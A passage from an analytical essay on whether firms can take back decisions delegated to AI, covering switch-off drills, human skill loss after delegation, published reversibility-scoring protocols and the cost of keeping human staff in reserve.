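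The wholesaler should count all its sales, including those made by phone or through its branches, for the reason Alibaba's results show. If garages that see a bad price online phone to negotiate a better one, online sales alone will exaggerate the loss. The wholesaler should also record its margin, because staff could protect sales for three months by charging too little.

Four figures would then describe the layer reasonably well:

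- **Market-share loss**, with the period over which the firm measured it.
- **Contribution after reversion**, compared with the firm's fixed costs.
- **Break-even cost gap**, the largest increase in unit cost that the firm could pass on alone without making a loss.
- **Break-even number of firms**, how many competitors would have to revert too before the firm could afford it.

In the five-firm market with an elasticity of −4, the break-even cost gap is 2.6, about half of what reversion costs. To avoid a loss, the firm also needs three of its four competitors to revert with it. With two, it would still lose 1, which is small enough that a slight error in the elasticity could change whether two are enough.

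A trial in 10 areas will probably make reversion look easier than it is. The wholesaler might manage the trial with a few people borrowed from other departments, but it would need about ten times as many for all 100 areas. Competitors are also unlikely to respond to a small trial. If the wholesaler raised its prices everywhere, they might advertise to its customers or raise their own prices a little. However, a garage chain with branches in several areas could order wherever the price was lower, which would exaggerate the loss in the trial areas.

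A single firm cannot test what happens when it and its competitors switch off their algorithms together. A regulator could test this by introducing a restriction in some regions before others and collecting sales and profit data from every firm. To measure the effect of taking pricing back from the software, it would have to restrict the delegation itself, because a rule like the one for RealPage would leave the software setting prices in every region.

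## Proposals for testing reversibility before delegating

The wholesaler's trial in ten delivery areas might show that people can no longer set its prices, but by then the old pricing team would have left long ago. It would be better to find this out before delegating. Several recent proposals score reversibility in advance, though they do not all define it the same way.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a framework from Google DeepMind, define reversibility as how far the effects of a task can be undone. Drafting an email is reversible, for example, but sending it is not. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) similarly sorts an AI agent's actions before the agent takes them, and argues that an undo command does not justify autonomy unless someone has verified that the recovery works. Both approaches would help a firm clean up after a halt. But the wholesaler can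 reverse any single price the next morning and still be unable to take pricing back, so a firm also has to score the reversibility of the delegation as a whole.

### The "When Not to Automate" protocol

Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), in *When Not to Automate*, come closer to doing this. They work at Santander AI Lab, part of the Spanish banking group, and their protocol, published in July, assesses a job before the firm decides whether to automate it. The job has to pass five gates in order. The first requires a net benefit of at least 15%. The other four score risks from 0 to 1: losing unwritten knowledge, losing resilience, exposure to regulation and losing trust. A score of 0.70 or more at any of these four gates rules out full automation. A job that passes all five can still fail if the weighted average of its four risk scores reaches 0.60.

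Two of the inputs deal directly with taking a decision back. The recovery score is

0.5 × backup + 0.5 × (1 − hours ÷ 48)

where "backup" is 0.3 if a manual process exists and 0.7 if it does not, and "hours" is the downtime the firm can tolerate, up to a maximum of 48. The reversal score is the cost of restoring human oversight divided by €500,000, up to a maximum of 1. Higher scores mean more risk.

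One of the paper's examples is loan approval at a UK bank. The bank has no manual backup and can tolerate 24 hours of downtime, so its recovery score is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.60. The protocol rescales this to 0.64 because the formula can only give values from 0.15 to 0.85. Restoring human oversight would cost €200,000, which gives a reversal score of 0.4.

Neither number decides the outcome. Recovery has a 35% weight in the resilience score, which is 0.61 and passes. Reversal has a 20% weight in the regulatory score, which is 0.85 and fails, so the AI may approve loans only under human supervision. The other regulatory inputs, such as the legal requirement for human oversight, already contribute 0.77, so the job would get the same verdict whether restoring oversight were free or cost €50 million.

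The reversal score also makes no difference for the wholesaler, but for the opposite reason. Its pricing affects customers but involves no credit decisions, sensitive data or regulators. Even if the firm were in Spain, which has the highest country multiplier, and restoring human pricing cost tens of millions, its regulatory score would be about 0.34, less than half the failing mark.

The fixed cap is also the same for firms of every size. A cost of €500,000 would hardly matter to Santander but could ruin a small broker, yet both firms would score 1. Dividing the cost by the firm's cash reserves would be more informative. The recovery score is similarly capped at 48 hours, and it measures how long the firm can wait rather than how long it would take to get people working again. The backup question is a yes-or-no field, so a firm can answer yes without ever having tried its backup. Changing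 that answer moves the resilience score by only 0.10.

Rodríguez Arias and colleagues acknowledge that the weights come from a consensus within their lab, not from data on outcomes. The same inputs always produce the same decision, but nobody has measured whether two analysts would enter the same inputs. A manager who wants the automation approved has a reason to estimate the reversal cost at €150,000 rather than €400,000.

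The protocol has not yet been validated on real firms' results. Its published examples are stylised jobs, and a study comparing its verdicts with past automation decisions is under way but has no results yet. The lab checked that the verdicts in four examples would stay the same if the thresholds were raised by 14%. This shows the verdicts are fairly stable, but they could still be wrong.

The protocol also assumes by default that resilience risk falls by 0.02 a year as AI becomes more reliable. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, give a reason to doubt this. In their model, a firm chooses how much practice to give staff who look for errors alongside an automated checker. With the weakest checker, staff and software together find 86.8% of errors, and staff alone find 75.0% when the checker first fails. With the strongest checker, they find 99.3%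 together, but the firm stops giving staff routine practice, and staff alone find 21.5% when the checker first fails. Although these results are simulated, they show how better AI could make outages rarer and each one more damaging.

### The enrichment paradox

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, published in March, model how skill and delegation affect each other over time:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

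dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD(1 − D)D̄

H is people's capability, D is the share of tasks they delegate and K is the AI's capability, all on a scale from 0 to 1. In the first equation, people learn from the tasks they still do, and learn faster if they already know something, while delegation makes them forget. The small number ε lets them relearn from almost nothing. In the second equation, people delegate more when the AI is better than they are and when others delegate more (D̄ is the average). The other Greek letters set how fast people learn (α), forget (β), react to the AI's advantage (γ) and copy others (δ).

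In these equations, delegation reduces skill, which increases the AI's advantage and encourages more delegation. Park and colleagues simulated 100 people with a starting capability of about 0.80 over 200 time steps.

| AI capability (K) | Human capability at the end |
|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | Above 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.59 |
| 0.90 | 0.16 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 |

Capability falls most steeply when K is about 0.85, which the paper calls the critical threshold.

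The paper's main policy claim is that doing 20% of tasks without AI preserves 92% more capability. In the simulation with K at 0.90, this practice raises final capability from 0.159 to 0.305. The gain is large relative to a very low baseline, but people who started at about 0.80 would still lose more than 60% of their capability. Keeping capability above 0.5, the paper's threshold for resilience, requires doing 40% of tasks without AI.

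The paper fitted the model to two kinds of data. The first was single results from studies of students, endoscopists, GPS users and pilots, which it used to estimate a forgetting rate for each group. The result for endoscopists was the Polish fall in detection, whose cause is uncertain. These fits do not test the model, because one rate can always be adjusted to match one number. The second kind of data was 102 average scores in the PISA school mathematics tests, from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, with internet adoption standing in for delegation. The model fitted these scores closely, but many other things changed in schools over those years, and the paper does not claim to show causation.

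The PISA analysis also used delegation values from the data, so it tested only the first equation, and the threshold depends on the second. The collapse and the benefit of 20% practice have therefore been shown only in simulation. Park and colleagues call the threshold a hypothesis.

The paper's claim that the loss is practically irreversible is weaker still. According to its supplement, if people lost all capability and the AI were then removed, they would need about 2,000 time units to get back to a capability of 0.5. Solving the first equation with the paper's baseline values gives about 92, because learning speeds up as capability returns. People with a capability of 0.159 who gave up AI completely would return to 0.80 in about 60 time units. In this model, people are trapped mainly because they keep delegating while the AI is better, much like Banerjee and Singh's bank, which could return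 to loan officers but never wants to.

Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, also reject the idea that skill loss is absolutely irreversible, because memory research has long found that people relearn a skill faster than they first learned it. The danger they see is that someone may need the skill before there is time to recover it. They do expect skill to collapse at some threshold, and propose looking for it by testing the same people repeatedly. If each person's skill collapses at a different point, the group average can decline smoothly and hide the individual collapses.

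### Setting the amount of practice

Margondai and colleagues recommend scheduled work without AI, but acknowledge that no intervention has yet been shown to prevent long-term skill loss. The kind of practice may matter as much as the amount. In a logic-puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people who had asked an AI for help did worse once it was removed. Their later skill was linked more closely to how much they had kept reasoning independently than to how often they had asked for help. Weaker players may have asked for more help, so this does not prove that the AI caused the difference. But it suggests that scheduled days without AI would achieve little if staff put off difficult cases until they could use it again.

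Some safety rules already require regular practice. Gan and Gan report that US nuclear reactor operators must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts a quarter to stay active. Those who fall short need 40 hours of supervised work before they can resume. Airline pilots must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. Reactor operators also take an annual operating test. Firms should adopt a similar test before they set required hours of practice, because if staff who spend 10% of their time working without AI still meet the minimum standard, there is little reason to require 20%.

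### A combined switch-off test

Without a validated formula, a firm would learn most by switching the AI off and measuring what happens. The best time for the first test is during a pilot, while the people who used to make the decisions are still there and their results can serve as a baseline. An insurer with 40 branches could then repeat the test every year:

1. **Set a minimum service level.** The insurer might require staff to decide 90% of claims within ten working days and get at least 75% right.
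2. **Check the legal right.** It records the notice period and exit charges, and asks the supplier to confirm in writing what data it would return.
3. **Stop the AI in eight randomly chosen branches.** It records the halt time and any actions that take effect after the order to stop.
4. **Have staff do the work.** It measures their unassisted performance and each branch's reversion time. Other branches may not lend them staff.
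5. **Compare sales with the other 32 branches.** This gives an estimate of market-share loss.
6. **Restore the AI.** Staff check that it is using live data and reconcile its records before it decides any claims.

Financial firms that already have to test their exit plans could use this as the test. A firm with only one office could randomly choose weeks instead of branches, but it would need long gaps between the chosen weeks because staff who practised in one would do better in the next.

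The minimum has to cover quality as well as speed. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) points out that a failing AI system can keep answering on time while its answers get worse, and the same applies to hurried people. The minimum should also cover both missed errors and sound work wrongly flagged as faulty. In one of Gan and Gan's examples, staff working without the checker, with the same skill in both cases, find 50.0% of errors if they may wrongly flag 5% of sound work and 78.9% if they may wrongly flag 20%.

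The insurer should also set a lower limit at which it ends the test early to protect customers. If a branch has not met the minimum after eight weeks, the insurer should record its reversion time as "more than eight weeks", because leaving that branch out would make the average look better than it is.

### Short drills and permanent exits

A short drill can make a permanent exit look easier than it would be, even if its measurements are accurate. Suppose the insurer receives 1,000 claims a week and its staff can decide 800 without AI. After a two-week drill it has a backlog of 400 claims, which takes half a week to clear by hand and perhaps an afternoon with the AI back on. In a permanent exit, the backlog would reach 1,600 after eight weeks, and new claims would wait two weeks for a decision. After nine months it would reach 7,800, with a wait of almost ten weeks. The staff work equally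 well throughout, but the shortage of staff only becomes clear over the longer period.

Skills can also decline during a long exit before new recruits are ready. In Gan and Gan's example, a firm loses 10% of its capability each period, and new training starts to help after four. To stay above its minimum capability until then, the firm needs to start 37% above that level. Without that margin, it would fall below the minimum even if it kept a promise to train people when the AI fails.

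Managers can make a planned drill easier by choosing a quiet month and cancelling leave. A drill may also switch off the claims model but leave the document-reading and fraud-screening software running, even though a dispute with the supplier of all three could remove them together. The insurer could reduce these problems by choosing the dates at random, switching off related systems together and running at least one branch without AI for a full quarter. Even then, a drill shows more reliably that a firm cannot revert than that it can.

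### An insurer with four months of cash

A smaller insurer has delegated all its claims decisions to AI. It can leave its supplier on 60 days' notice and halt the system within an hour. But it would need nine months to rehire and train enough claims handlers to reach its minimum service level. During that time it would lose €1 million a month, and it has €4 million in cash.

| Layer | Measure | Result | Limit | Outcome |
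|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal right | Notice period | 60 days | At most 90 days | Pass |
| Technical switch-off | Halt time | 1 hour | At most 4 hours | Pass |
| Retained skill | Reversion time | 9 months | At most 6 months | Fail |
| Economic survival | Cash at the reduced margin | 4 months | At least the reversion time | Fail |

If the insurer stopped the AI today, it would run out of money five months before its new team was ready.

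An average score would hide this. Suppose each layer is scored from 0 to 100: notice from a year to none, halt time from 24 hours to instant, reversion time from two years to instant, and cash from none to a year's worth. The insurer scores 84, 96, 63 and 33, an average of 69, which would pass if the pass mark were 60. Removing the notice period and cutting the halt time to a minute would raise the average to 74, but the insurer would still run out of money in month four.

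With separate limits, a fast halt cannot make up for a lack of cash. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues use separate gates for a similar reason, but each gate contains an average. If the insurer can leave claims for two days without harm, it gets the best mark for downtime. The nine months count only as training time, which adds at most 0.05 to a knowledge score that fails only at 0.70 or higher.

The insurer might still manage a planned exit. It could start hiring now, keep the AI running for five months and then use its cash to cover the last four months, if it could also afford the recruits' wages in the meantime. This only works if the AI is still fit to use and the supplier is willing to keep providing it. An insurer that discovers its model has been wrongly rejecting claims cannot keep using it for another five months.

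### Whether a reserve is worth its cost

A finance director could object that keeping spare claims handlers and running drills is wasteful insurance against something that may never happen. Suppose the reserve costs this insurer €600,000 a year and cuts its reversion time to two months. The reserve pays for itself on average if

p × (loss without the reserve − loss with it) > €600,000

where p is the probability each year that the insurer has to give up AI suddenly.

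With the reserve, an exit leads to two months of losses, or €2 million. Without it, the insurer fails and its owners lose €40 million. The reserve therefore saves €38 million in an exit and is worth having if p is above about 1.6%. If p is 3%, the reserve saves €1.14 million a year on average, nearly twice its cost.

The objection holds if the insurer can survive without the reserve. An insurer rich enough to bear all nine months of losses would lose €9 million, so the reserve would save it only €7 million. If p is 3%, that saving is worth €210,000 a year, far less than the reserve costs. The reserve would be justified only if p exceeded 8.6%.

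A second AI supplier can also make the reserve a poor investment. If another model could take over in four out of five sudden exits, the probability of needing people would fall from 3% to 0.6%. Even the poorer insurer would then save only €228,000 a year on average. However, a second model would not help if a regulator required people to make the decisions, or if both models had the same fault. Gan and Gan add that a firm may need no reserve if it can safely postpone the work, suspend the service or bring in outside experts in time.

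Staff can also leave and take their skills with them. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models a firm that decides how much to involve workers when AI does the job better. If workers cannot change employers, the only reason to involve them is to keep them as a fallback, and that reason weakens as the AI becomes more reliable. If workers can move, rivals may get part of the benefit of the firm's training. But jobs that build skills also attract workers, so when pay is fixed, competition for staff can make training more worthwhile.

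The hardest number to estimate is p, the probability of a sudden exit. An insurer that has used AI for three years without one can hardly tell a 1% risk from a 5% risk, since it would probably have seen no exit in either case. Yet the reserve is a waste of money at 1% and clearly worthwhile at 5%. A fixed minimum for unassisted performance avoids this problem because the firm can meet it without knowing p. In Gan and Gan's simulation, requiring that staff could find at least half of all errors without the checker added nothing to costs with the two weaker checkers and about 15% with the strongest.

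The calculation so far also counts only the owners' losses. If the insurer failed, policyholders could be left with unpaid claims. In Gan and Gan's model, a firm that bears 30% of the harm from its errors keeps less than a quarter of the capability it would keep if it bore all the harm. So even if the finance director is right that the reserve isn't worth €600,000 a year to the owners, a regulator could be right to require it.
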